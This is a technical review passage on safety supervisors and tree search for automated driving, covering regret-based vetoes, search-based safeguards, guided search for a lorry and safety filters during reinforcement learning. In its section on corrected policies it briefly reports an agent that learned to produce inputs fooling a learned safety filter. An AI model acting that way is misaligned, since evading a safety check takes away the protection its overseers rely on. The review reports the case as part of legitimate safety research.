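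Those epochs also all repeated one scene, with the vehicles starting in the same places. Even if they were independent trials of one finished policy, 1,500 epochs without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 0.2% at 95% confidence, and only for that scene.

The experiment most needs a comparison with a supervisor that doesn't use regret. Earlier supervisors, such as the one by Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, already replaced risky actions after a short look ahead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cut collisions significantly, but object that such supervisors treat the other vehicles too simply. They could have tested this objection by running their own supervisor with a simpler prediction, such as that every driver keeps to their lane, or that a driver pulls out whenever the time-to-collision exceeds 2.5 s. The second rule would make nearly the same predictions as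 the regret model with its fitted constants.

It isn't clear how many of the 129 collisions depended on predicting a human decision. Chen and colleagues name two main causes, the ego vehicle changing lanes into another vehicle and another vehicle cutting in ahead of it. Any supervisor that can see the neighbouring lane could prevent much of the first kind. They don't report separate numbers for the two kinds, so the whole improvement might have come from the first.

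### Later models of drivers and risk

Later driver models also assume that people differ in how they respond to risk, but the ones below don't use regret. The model in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals* (2023) gives each driver an upper and a lower limit for perceived risk. An incentive function adjusts both limits to reflect traffic rules and customs. In a queue, for example, the following driver is normally responsible for preventing a collision, so the same perceived risk gives that driver more reason to act.

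The researchers fitted the limits separately for each of 18 drivers, who had worked in nine pairs, with each pair merging ten times under each of 11 conditions. The human drivers collided in 28 of the 990 trials, and the simulated drivers in 29. This makes the simulated drivers much more useful for testing a supervisor than ones that always leave room when pulling out. However, the researchers simulated the same trials they had used for fitting, and similar totals don't prove that the collisions happened for similar reasons.

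*Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) accounts for the time a decision takes. It uses a drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then acts. Drivers who are sensitive to risk gather evidence faster and have a lower threshold, so they start to avoid a collision sooner. Less sensitive drivers react late, for instance to the danger of a rear-end collision or to a danger that arises during a lane change. The regret formula does not include this delay. It gives a decision for each set of speeds and gaps, so it does not distinguish a driver who notices the danger half a second late from one who notices it at once.

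*Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024) adds a driver's type and errors to a calculation of collision risk. The researchers compared this model with one that has no information about the driver, using simulated variations of six situations, including a motorcycle changing lanes and a pedestrian stepping out. Their simulator treated vehicles as moving points. They set the driver's type and error before each run and kept them fixed throughout, whereas a car on the road would have to infer both from a few seconds of observation.

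Psychological models are still uncommon in this field. In late 2025, Chen, Chen and colleagues objected in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Decision-Making Framework for Autonomous Lane-Change* that most deep-learning frameworks for lane changes focus on physical variables and neglect the driver's risk tolerance and sense of urgency.

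## Tree search that steps in when a learned policy is about to take a risk

The regret-based supervisor looks 0.7 s ahead and has one fixed replacement for each kind of unsafe action. A tree search can look several seconds ahead, allow for different reactions from the other drivers, and compare several replacement actions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Mo, Pei and Wu (2022) add a tree search to a reinforcement learning agent. A risk module predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the predicted state is risky, the search looks for a safer action, and an additional reward term marks the risky one. In several random overtaking scenarios, the agent converged faster and behaved more safely than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, though the paper's abstract gives no collision rates.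 The search starts only when the module predicts a risky state, so it cannot correct a dangerous action that the module fails to detect.

In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead run the search at every decision and use its results to decide whether to correct the policy.

### Testing the policy's own action first

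Every 0.75 s, the driving policy proposes an acceleration and, if it wants to change lanes, a sideways move of a sixth of a lane. The search compares this proposal with alternatives built from hard braking, light braking, coasting and light acceleration. A full lane change takes six sideways moves, or 4.5 s, so the safeguard can still abort it halfway through.

The reward is 5 for every step without a collision and 0 after a collision. It doesn't include speed or comfort, because the driving policy handles those. The search looks 12 steps (9 s) ahead with a discount factor of 0.95, so a future without a collision has a total discounted reward of 45.96. The search simulates the other drivers using the IDM and MOBIL with 500 guesses at each driver's parameters, and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the car's last movement well.

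Cao and colleagues change ordinary Monte Carlo tree search in two places. When the search reaches a new state, it takes the action that the driving policy would take there, so the first simulation shows what happens if the safeguard does nothing. In a state it has visited before, it selects the action with

$$a=\arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}+\delta(s,a)\right]$$

This is the usual upper confidence bound plus a term δ, which is 1 for the policy's own action and 0 for every other. With c = 10, the exploration term is at first much larger than δ. For example, it is 6.8 for an action with 10 of the first 100 visits. It shrinks as the visits add up, so δ has more influence and the search keeps returning to the policy's action unless an alternative looks clearly better.

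Cao and colleagues write that the search won't explore alternatives until it has fully evaluated the driving policy. The printed formula doesn't enforce this, because an action the search hasn't tried yet gets an infinite exploration bonus. The search evaluates the policy fairly mainly because it continues every new branch with the policy's own actions.

After 1,200 iterations, the safeguard drops the exploration term and picks the action with the largest Q + δ. It therefore overrides the policy only if some alternative a satisfies

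$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})>1$$

This is the activation function, and the 1 is its threshold. Cao and colleagues treat the second value as the value of following the policy throughout. But the search can also switch to other actions deeper in the tree, so the second value is closer to the value of letting the policy act now and overriding it later if necessary. That suits a safeguard meant to intervene late, provided that the later override works.

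The safeguard may intervene only if the car ahead is also closer than the distance required by responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel and Mobileye. The required distance is long enough for the ego vehicle to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes to a stop as hard as it can.

### From proposal to replacement

In the earlier overtaking scene, the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and a car 30 m ahead travels at 15 m/s. This time, the car in the left lane is 25 m behind and travelling at 30 m/s, and a fourth car follows the ego vehicle closely. A learned policy proposes holding speed and starting to move left. The rewards and the threshold below come from Cao and colleagues, but the collision shares are invented for illustration.

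With the paper's reaction time of 0.75 s and braking of 4 m/s², the RSS distance is about 43 m. The actual gap is 30 m, so the safeguard may intervene.

The search first simulates the proposal. The ego vehicle pulls out, the driver behind brakes, and the simulation returns 45.96. Later simulations draw other guesses about that driver, and in some of them the driver doesn't slow down. The fast car then arrives after 2.5 s, during the fourth step, when the ego vehicle has moved 2.2 m sideways and is in its path. Such a simulation earns only three rewards, worth 14.26 in total. If every collision happens in the fourth step, the final comparison might look like this:

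| Action | Simulations with a collision | Average return | Return plus δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out (the policy's proposal) | 10% | 42.79 | 43.79 |
| Stay in lane and coast | 4% | 44.70 | 44.70 |
| Stay in lane and brake lightly | 0% | 45.96 | 45.96 |
| Stay in lane and brake hard | 1% | 45.65 | 45.65 |

The safeguard replaces pulling out with light braking. Hard braking ranks second because the car behind sometimes hits the ego vehicle. After 0.75 s the process starts again, and once the fast car has passed, the policy can propose pulling out again and the safeguard can accept it.

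If only 2% of the simulations of pulling out had ended in a collision, pulling out would have scored 46.33 and the ego vehicle would have done so. In this scene, the decision changes at a collision rate of 3.2%.

### What the simulations found

Cao and colleagues ran six sets of 15,000 simulated drives on a three-lane highway. Each drive lasted 30 s unless it ended in a collision. The two sets in each pair had the same driving policy, permitted manoeuvres and starting traffic, and differed only in the safeguard. One driving policy was the Gipps model, a formula that keeps a safe distance and never changes lanes. The other combined the IDM and MOBIL with ordinary parameters.

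The braking-only benchmark brakes hard whenever the gap falls below the RSS distance. The benchmark for braking and steering uses reachable sets to account for the worst the surrounding cars could do, then picks the lane where a collision is furthest away.

| Driving policy | Permitted manoeuvres | Benchmark | Collisions, benchmark → new safeguard | Interventions per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
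| Gipps | Braking | RSS distance | 61 → 54 | 92.6 → 58.3 |
| Gipps | Braking and lane changes | Reachable sets | 66 → 43 | 96.3 → 51.0 |
| IDM and MOBIL | Braking and lane changes | Reachable sets | 106 → 78 | 167.7 → 80.5 |

The drop from 61 to 54 collisions could easily be chance. The other two differences are each about two standard errors if the collisions are independent, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The drop in interventions is far too large to be chance. However, the drop relative to the RSS benchmark follows partly from the design, because the new safeguard is allowed to act only when that benchmark would already be braking.

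With the Gipps policy and steering allowed, the interventions also shifted from hard brakes, which fell from 687 to 28, to lane changes, which rose from about 6 to 340. Worst-case reasoning rules out most lane changes, including some that would have prevented a collision.

The simulated traffic was deliberately reckless, with desired time gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 s. To estimate collision rates, Cao and colleagues weighted each collision by how much more or less likely its circumstances are in ordinary traffic than in the simulator. For the Gipps policy with braking alone, the estimated rates were 8.0 collisions per million kilometres with the benchmark and 4.8 with the new safeguard. The new safeguard reduced the raw collision count by 11% but the weighted rate by 40%, which suggests that a few heavily weighted collisions had a large influence. Cao and colleagues give no margins of error for these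 rates.

They also report that traffic moved about 5% faster with the new safeguard, but the tables don't match the experiment. Fifteen thousand drives of at most 30 s last at most 125 hours in total, yet the tables list about 128 hours for the benchmarks and 122 for the new safeguard, over nearly the same distance. In drives of fixed duration, a faster car would cover more distance. One collision rate is also wrong, since 66 collisions in 7,194 km is 9.2 per 1,000 km, not the 8.2 listed in the table.

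More importantly, the experiment lacks some comparisons. Every set had a safeguard, so the results don't show how many collisions the policies would have had on their own. The framework accepts any driving policy, but both policies tested were fixed formulas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the search catches a learned policy's mistakes. As in the work of Hoel and colleagues, the search predicted other drivers with the same formulas that the simulator used to move them, although it had to estimate the parameters and the simulator added noise.

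### Where to put the threshold

A threshold of 1 reward point is hard to judge until it is converted into a collision probability. If the best alternative is free of risk, the safeguard overrides the policy when the chance of a collision exceeds:

- 2.2% for a collision in the next step
- 5.1% for a collision in the seventh step, about 5 s away
- 35% for a collision in the last step of the search, about 9 s away

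Tolerating danger that is further off is reasonable, since the safeguard can intervene again in 0.75 s. But a 2% chance of an immediate collision is a very large risk on a public road, because a driver who routinely accepted it would soon crash.

Lowering the threshold would make the safeguard stricter, but also more sensitive to noise in the search's estimates. Suppose that 3% of the simulations of an action end in a collision in the fourth step. The standard error of the action's average return is then about 0.8 after 50 visits and 0.3 after 300. With a threshold of 0.1, the safeguard would often intervene because of sampling noise alone. Cao and colleagues say they use a threshold because of estimation error. They set it by hand and tested only one value. A much lower threshold would require many more simulations per decision or a better way of finding the rare collisions.

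Needless interventions can be dangerous too. In this simulated traffic, a car travelling at 30 m/s may be only 9 or 10 m behind the one ahead, so every hard brake risks a rear-end collision. Cao and colleagues say their method improves on the RSS benchmark largely because the search accounts for the surrounding vehicles and avoids collisions with cars behind.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a guard that looks ahead on learned robot policies instead of cars, and measured both the harm it prevented and the harm it caused. The guard's predictions were perfect because it had an exact simulator. It made the robots safer in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, it prevented 122 of 500 episodes from being unsafe, but made 7 unsafe that would otherwise have been safe. An intervention can therefore do harm even when the prediction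 behind it is right, because the replacement action changes what happens next.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give bounds on both safety and performance. Their rule overrides an action if its estimated probability of failure exceeds that of a backup policy by more than η. If the estimates are suitably cautious, the corrected policy's discounted probability of failure exceeds the backup policy's by at most η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and η = 0.01, that limit is 0.20, because the policy may use the 1% allowance at every step.

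The corrector can also reduce reward by blocking good actions. If P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an override, the loss is at most 2P/(1 − γ) plus the learning algorithm's own shortfall. For P = 1%, the first term is 0.4, out of a possible return of 20. Lowering η tightens the bound on failures but tends to raise P.

Wagener et al. and Cao et al. both compare the proposed action with an alternative instead of applying a fixed limit to its risk. When a collision is likely whatever the ego vehicle does, a fixed limit would rule out nearly every action, whereas a comparison replaces the policy's action only if the alternative is better.

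### Whether a corrected policy learns to be safe

A policy that trains behind a corrector may learn to avoid dangerous actions, or it may learn to rely on the corrector to fix them. In their junction experiment, Bouton and colleagues compared the trained car with one that chose at random among the permitted actions. Neither car had any collisions, but the random one took 76 to 87 time steps on average to cross, at least three times as many as the trained car. Training made the car faster, but the restriction on its actions was enough to keep it safe. The trained car also never received the collision penalty, so it could not learn from it.

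When a corrector replaces actions, as in this section's two systems, the learner also faces a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose the highest safe acceleration is −1 m/s² and the corrector changes any unsafe proposal to the nearest safe one. Proposals of 0 and +2 m/s² both become −1 m/s² and earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer 0 m/s², the milder mistake.

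In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated teams of three robots to cross an arena with four obstacles. A safety filter changed each proposed action as little as possible while limiting how fast a robot could approach another robot or an obstacle. No collisions occurred during training with the filter. When the researchers removed it, a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes. The robots still reached all their goals, but they had not learned to avoid one another.

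Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. Aliasing led the algorithm to overvalue unsafe proposals, because the filter had always hidden their consequences. The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contained almost no examples of how to get out of one.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

Some methods penalize the learner in proportion to how far the corrector changed its action. Markgraf and colleagues cite studies in which a proportional penalty often worked better than a constant one or none. Mo and colleagues attach an additional reward, presumably a negative one, to risky actions, which also helps the agent learn which proposals were bad. But a penalty isn't always enough. In the three-robot task, an agent trained with both an intervention penalty and a reward for respecting the filter's limits still collided in 44% of episodes without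 the filter.

**Treating an override as the end of the episode.** Wagener and colleagues give the learner a reward of −1 for each override and count no reward after it, much as the regret-based supervisor does with its vetoes. They prove that, even without the corrector, a policy that is nearly optimal for this modified task is almost as safe as the backup policy, apart from the allowance for η and errors in the risk estimates. The proof requires that every state in which the corrector can intervene also has an action it would accept. In simulated robot tasks, their policies ran safely without intervention after training.

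In the three-robot task, an algorithm that learned only from the actions carried out collided in 8.0% of episodes without the filter, far fewer than 98.3%. With 16 robots, it collided in every episode because its data contained no near-collisions in crowded conditions.

Gadipudi and colleagues place simulated robots close to obstacles or each other, compute the filter's corrections, and train the policy to reproduce them. No robot has to execute a dangerous action for this training. Combined with learning from executed actions, it reduced collisions to zero in 300 episodes with three robots and the collision rate to 7.0% with 16. The policies also flew small quadrotors without a filter, and 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. However, all the robots in a team ran the same policy, whereas a car shares the road with drivers who haven't been trained to cooperate with it.

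How a policy responds to overrides also depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning, which assigns value to the action carried out, converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. This would suit a policy that will later drive alone, but Q-learning converges only if the program keeps trying every action, and a reliable corrector never lets it try the dangerous ones. Other algorithms adapt to the overrides and may learn to avoid them in unwelcome ways. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

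Other researchers accept that the policy depends on the corrector and keep the corrector in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical, because the policy learns which tactics avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through the filter, and leaves safety out of the task reward.

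For a car, this is reasonable as long as the corrector works. If the sensors miss a vehicle, the search simulates an empty lane and approves the manoeuvre, and the policy may never have learned to hesitate there. Engineers could measure how much a driving policy depends on its corrector by turning it off in simulation after training and counting the collisions, as Gadipudi and colleagues did with their robots. The fixed policies that Cao and colleagues used don't need this test, but a learned policy trained with the corrector on would.

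## A neural network that guides the tree search

In the previous section, a tree search corrected an existing policy. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, combines search and learning more closely. A neural network directs the search towards promising moves, and the search results become the network's training data. The program reached superhuman strength, although researchers have since trained opponents that exploit blind spots in similar Go programs.

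Hoel and colleagues adapted the method to a 12 m lorry on a simulated four-lane highway. Go suits the method because both players see the whole board, the positions are discrete, and the program can train by playing against itself. On a highway, positions and speeds are continuous, and other drivers' habits are hidden. Because those drivers are not copies of the program, it trains among simulated cars that follow the IDM and MOBIL.

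### Priors and values

The network takes the traffic scene as input and has two outputs. One is a prior probability for each of five actions: keep the current settings, lower or raise the cruise control setpoint, or change lanes left or right. The other is an estimate of the state's value, which is the expected discounted return from that state. The lorry's reward is at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.95 the value lies between 0 and 20.

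The priors enter the search through the selection rule:

$$UCB(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)}{Q_{\max}}+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)+1}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

P(s, a) is the prior, Q_max is 20, and c is 0.1. Unlike in plain Monte Carlo tree search, the exploration bonus is proportional to the prior, and it shrinks faster as an action is visited more often. The table applies the rule to the overtaking scene, using the average returns from the first section and made-up priors.

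| Action | Prior | Average return | Score after 1 visit each | Score after 60, 30 and 10 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.720 | 0.703 |
| Overtake | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.730 | 0.683 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.510 | 0.509 |

When each action has been visited once, the prior is enough to make the search try overtaking again. After 100 visits, the simulated returns outweigh the prior, and the search goes back to following. A wrong prior therefore wastes some simulations but doesn't determine the decision if the search runs for long enough.

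Hoel and colleagues put the "+ 1" under the square root so that the rule picks the action with the highest prior when the search first reaches a state. All actions have the same value at that point. AlphaGo Zero's formula lacks the "+ 1", so all the bonuses are also zero and the choice is random.

The value estimate replaces the rollout, so the search evaluates the network once instead of simulating another 15 s of traffic. A good estimate also accounts for events far beyond those 15 s.

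Progressive widening still limits how many next states each action gets. With the settings described in the first section, an action gets its first two next states on its first two visits, but a third only after about 11 visits and a fifth after about 100. On other visits, the search continues from a randomly chosen existing next state, which is how the tree becomes deep. The next states differ only because the simulator adds random noise to the other cars' accelerations, not because they represent different kinds of driver.

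### How the search trains the network

Each training episode begins with a random traffic scene. The program runs 2,000 search iterations before every decision and then draws an action at random. The probability π(a) of drawing action a is proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 1.1, this probability is close to the action's share of the visits. If four actions receive 1,400, 300, 200 and 100 visits, the first gets a probability of 66%, slightly below its 70% share. During training, the program also mixes random noise into the priors, with a weight of 25%, so that it keeps trying actions to which the network assigns a low probability. After training, it takes the most visited action.

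At the end of the episode, the program calculates the discounted return z that the lorry actually earned from each state onwards. Each state then has two targets, π for the priors and z for the value, and training minimizes

$$\ell=c_1\,(z-V)^2-c_2\sum_a \pi(a)\log P(a)+c_3\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes errors in the value, the second penalizes priors that differ from the search result π, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually a better policy than the priors. Training the network to match π gives the next search better priors to start from, and that search then produces better targets.

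Performance in ordinary highway driving settled after about 100,000 decisions, or some 20 hours of driving. An earlier deep Q-learning program by some of the same researchers needed about ten times as many samples on a similar task. But each sample takes much more computation here, because the search runs 2,000 iterations per decision, or 200 million in total. The extra computation is worthwhile if driving data are scarce, but less obviously so in a simulator.

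### Guessing the other drivers' habits

To simulate the traffic, the search needs each driver's IDM and MOBIL parameters, such as the desired speed, time gap and politeness. The lorry's sensors measure only positions and speeds, so Hoel and colleagues estimate the parameters with a particle filter. The filter holds 500 guesses, called particles. At every step it draws a new set of 500 from the old one, favouring those with high weights, and simulates each for 0.75 s. It then weights each particle by how well the simulated speed v̂ matches the observed speed v:

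$$W=\exp\left(-\frac{(v-\hat v)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=0.5\ \text{m/s}$$

A particle that wrongly predicts a lane change, or misses one, keeps a fifth of this weight. The filter also adds noise to a tenth of the particles, because repeated resampling would otherwise soon turn all 500 into copies of a few guesses.

Suppose the lorry observes a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind another at 15 m/s. According to the IDM, a normal driver would slow by 3.8 m/s in one step, an aggressive driver by 1.5 m/s and a timid driver by 6 m/s. Leaving aside the noise in each simulation, if the car slows by 3.5 m/s, the normal guess gets a weight of about 0.8, the aggressive one 0.0003 and the timid one practically zero, so one instance of hard braking is enough to identify the driver's type.

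Most of the time, though, drivers aren't braking hard. In the IDM, a car on an empty road at its desired speed has zero acceleration, whatever its time gap or braking parameters. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) ran into this problem in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*. Their filter, which Hoel and colleagues adopted along with the test design, could easily estimate the desired speed, but not the parameters that determine how a driver reacts when the ego vehicle moves in.

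The search by Hoel and colleagues uses only the particle with the highest weight and treats it as the truth. Calling this particle "most likely" overstates the case, because the filter draws new particles at every step and weights them by the latest observation. The highest weight therefore goes to the particle that best matched the last 0.75 s, partly by luck.

This choice discards the uncertainty. If 300 particles describe a driver who would make room for the lorry and 200 describe one who wouldn't, the search plans for only one of them. The safeguard by Cao and colleagues, by contrast, used many guesses in its simulations, so it could account for a small chance that the driver behind would fail to slow down. A search with a single guess also assigns no value to waiting a moment to find out what a driver is like, because it treats the guess as certain.

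Sunberg and colleagues tested planning on the most likely guess in a lane-changing task. They compared it with a search over all the particles, a planner that assumed every driver was normal, and one that knew every driver's true parameters. When the parameters varied independently, planning on the most likely guess was barely better than assuming that every driver was normal, while the search over all the particles closed about half the gap to perfect knowledge. When all the parameters depended on a single "aggressiveness" value, both methods closed the gap completely, because the other parameters could then be inferred from the desired speed.

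Hoel and colleagues gave their simulated drivers' parameters a correlation of 0.75. At that level, Sunberg and colleagues could recover most of the loss, so the single guess probably reduced performance only slightly in the lorry experiment. The reduction could be much larger on a real road if a driver's speed is only weakly related to their willingness to let others in. Neither group measured the correlation in real drivers.

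Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) ran a larger study, *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, with 5,000 simulations per setting. They tested a planner that used the average of the particles. It often reached its target lane but was less safe, which they attribute to overconfidence. Performance also dropped markedly when the simulated drivers' parameters had a wider range than the planner assumed. Assuming too wide a range did little harm, so they recommend that designers assume more variety than they expect.

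### Why the lorry never crashes

The tree search of Hoel and colleagues optimizes the lorry's speed and number of lane changes, using a reward with no penalty for collisions. The lorry receives 1 per step at its desired speed of 25 m/s, and the reward falls in proportion to the deviation from that speed, to 0.8 at 20 m/s. Each lane change subtracts 0.03, as much as driving 0.75 m/s too slowly for one step.

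The actions available to the search are designed to be safe. Before every decision, the program removes any lane change that would force the lorry or the car behind it to brake harder than a set limit. Within a lane, the IDM controls the lorry's speed, and Hoel and colleagues rely on it being collision-free. A poor search could slow the lorry or make it miss its exit, but couldn't make it crash, so the experiment doesn't show whether a guided search drives more safely than a plain one.

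Whether simulated cars avoid collisions also depends on how researchers implement the formulas. In the simulator of Sunberg and colleagues, the random noise could in principle cause a crash, so the program reduced the noise whenever that was about to happen. They justify this by saying that a real car would have a separate system to prevent crashes, and that drivers' behaviour in a crash is hard to model. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (2021) points out that nobody had rigorously examined whether the model's equations always have a proper solution, and suggests small changes to the acceleration that keep speeds from becoming negative.

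Dangerous driving can be measured even in a simulator without crashes. Sunberg and Kochenderfer counted an episode as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or drove slower than 15 m/s. Hoel and colleagues report no such measure, so their lorry may have gained some of its speed by making other vehicles brake.

### Results on the highway

Hoel and colleagues tested the lorry on two tasks, with 100 evaluation episodes each. In the first, it drove for 150 s among about 20 cars. In the second, it started in the leftmost lane and had to reach the rightmost lane by an exit 1,000 m away. They compared the guided search with plain tree search, which also used 2,000 iterations per decision, and with a driver that followed the IDM and MOBIL. In the exit task, the IDM and MOBIL driver moved right as soon as MOBIL's safety criterion allowed.

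In continuous driving, plain search was faster than the IDM and MOBIL driver. The guided search became faster than plain search after about 60,000 training steps. It also drove more calmly, choosing a lane change in 4.6% of its decisions, compared with 12% for plain search, and adjusting the cruise control in 5%, compared with 26%. The trained guided search drove faster with about 30 iterations than plain search did with 2,000.

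The differences at the exit were much larger:

| Method | Iterations per decision | Episodes that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL, moving right | none | 54% |
| Plain search | 2,000 | 70% |
| Trained network alone | 1 | 14% |
| Trained network with search | 10 | about 70% |
| Trained network with search | 2,000 | 100% |

The distances explain much of this. At 25 m/s, a rollout of 15 s covers 375 m, so plain search rarely simulates the exit from the starting point. The network's value estimate can include the exit from the start. In one scene, 300 m before the exit, the lorry had to slow down and then move to the right, behind a group of cars. Only the trained program with search found this solution.

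The rollouts may have handicapped the plain search unnecessarily. They followed the IDM and MOBIL, which change lanes to gain speed without accounting for an exit. Rollouts that moved right whenever it was safe might have narrowed the gap, and Hoel and colleagues already used such a rule as one of their comparisons.

Hoel and colleagues stress that the search can stop at any time, even after one iteration, and still return a reasonable decision. This holds for continuous driving, where the network alone beat the IDM and MOBIL driver. But at the exit, the network alone failed 86 times out of 100, far more often than the simple rule. The search time the lorry needs therefore depends on the task, and on the road it may not be clear in advance which situations need a longer search.

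### Traffic rules as logical formulas

Some mistakes are easier to state as rules than as rewards. Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019) present *WiseMove*, a program that combines learned manoeuvres, tree search and automatic checks of traffic rules. They write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, one rule requires the intersection to be clear whenever the car is in it, and another requires a car in the stop region to remain there until it has stopped.

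The program first learns five manoeuvres separately: keeping the lane, stopping, waiting, following and changing lanes. A second network then learns which manoeuvre to choose, and a tree search uses that network as its starting point. The program allows a manoeuvre only if its preconditions hold. It checks the rules at every time step, both in training and in the futures the search simulates. A violation ends the episode with a large negative reward.

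Adding rules during training made a big difference. The table shows in how many of 100 test episodes each manoeuvre was completed after 100,000 training steps, averaged over ten training runs.

| Manoeuvre | Without additional rules | With additional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 15.8 | 75.2 |
| Stop | 45.7 | 94.0 |
| Wait | 0.0 | 93.8 |
| Follow | 58.2 | 78.0 |
| Change lanes | 52.2 | 93.7 |

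Some of these rules are for safety, such as not getting too close to the car ahead. Others help the program learn, such as a rule against standing still, which makes it explore.

The full task was to cross an intersection with up to six other vehicles and no turning traffic. Without search, the program succeeded in 89.7% of episodes, broke a rule in 4.2% and collided in 4.4%. With search, it succeeded in 98.0%, broke a rule in 0.6% and collided in 1.4%. These figures overstate the benefit of search, because those without search are averages over ten separately trained networks, whereas all the runs with search used a single network that had scored 92% on its own. Comparing 92% with 98% is fairer, and by that measure the search still removed about three quarters of the failures.

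The remaining 1.4% is surprisingly high, since the simulated vehicles followed a deterministic program that a search could in principle predict exactly. Checking rules in a sample of possible futures shows only that those futures are acceptable, while a proof would have to cover every possible future.

### Searching over uncertain drivers

Later systems addressed some of what Hoel and colleagues had left out. *LeTS-Drive* (2019) trained a network to imitate a search that allowed for uncertainty about the people around the car, then used the network to guide that search among pedestrians. Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, repeated this training and guidance in a continuous loop, as in AlphaGo Zero, and applied it to dense city traffic in simulation. Their search accounts for each road user's intended route and whether that person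 is attentive or distracted. In this model, a distracted driver follows the intended path without reacting to anyone, a danger the IDM leaves out.

The objective also penalizes collisions. The penalty is 36,500 points for a collision at the top speed of 6 m/s, compared with 4 points for standing still for one step. Penalties this large disrupt learning, as the first section described, and Cai and Hsu had the same problem because the value changes abruptly near a collision. Their network therefore learns the collision penalty separately from the rest of the value, and the search adds the two.

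They also limit the damage a bad network can do. The planner calculates an upper and a lower bound for each new state without the network. If the network's estimate falls outside these bounds, the planner replaces it with the nearest bound. With unlimited planning time, the search provably comes close to the best plan, but only if traffic behaves as the model predicts. In their experiments, the closed loop beat planning alone, learning alone and the older approach of training the network once. The planner modelled attentive drivers with GAMMA, which the simulator also used for its traffic, so the test was again easier than real traffic.

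*BetaZero* (Moss, Corso and colleagues, 2023) addresses the single-guess problem more generally. Its search plans over the whole set of particles, and its network receives their average and spread as input, because the average alone proved inadequate. Updating hundreds of particles at every node takes a lot of computation, so the search runs fewer iterations, and two changes make better use of them. Progressive widening limits the actions as well as the next states, with the network proposing which action to add next. The training target combines visit counts with estimated values, because in a short search an action may have many visits merely from exploration. BetaZero outperformed other planners on various standard problems and in a mineral exploration task, but the researchers did not test it on driving.

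### Guided search without lanes

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026) applies guided search to a road without lane markings, where every vehicle is automated and may use the full width. Each vehicle runs its own search and chooses among 15 combinations of forward and sideways acceleration every 0.25 s. The program does not remove dangerous actions before the search, so collisions measure the quality of the search, unlike in the lorry experiment.

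The design is otherwise simpler than the one from 2019. The network learns once, by copying plain searches of 1,000 iterations, and supplies only priors. Rollouts of at most six steps (1.5 s) still estimate the value. The search assumes that all the neighbours keep their speed, which is false because they run searches of their own. This mismatch makes the test more demanding than one in which the planner and the traffic share the same formula.

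The table shows the number of collisions in one simulated hour on a 500 m road with 12,000 vehicles, averaged over five runs. The network without search had 61.

| Iterations per decision | Plain search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 384.8 | 400.8 |
| 50 | 63.6 | 95.4 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

Guidance cut the iterations needed to avoid all collisions from 500 to 200. With only 50 iterations, guidance made the search worse, and the vehicles collided more often than with the network alone. Peridis and colleagues suggest that the network's guidance suits long searches because it was trained on them. In the lorry's exit task, though, ten iterations were enough to do much better than the network alone.

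The choice of which vehicles to consider mattered more than the network. At 9,400 vehicles per hour and 1,000 iterations, plain search averaged 25.8 collisions when each vehicle considered only those ahead, and none when it also considered those behind. At 12,000 vehicles per hour, the simulation could not continue unless each vehicle also considered those behind.

Fewer iterations also don't guarantee faster decisions, because evaluating the network takes time (44 ms for the 241 states nearest the root). Peridis and colleagues say their timings aren't representative of a real-time system because they used a mixture of programming languages.

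The five runs with 12,000 vehicles cover about 30,000 vehicle-kilometres. If there were no collisions over that distance, it would rule out only collision rates above about one per 10,000 km at 95% confidence. This limit would apply only to traffic in which every vehicle runs the same program and moves aside for faster ones.

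## Tree search and learned human-likeness on public roads

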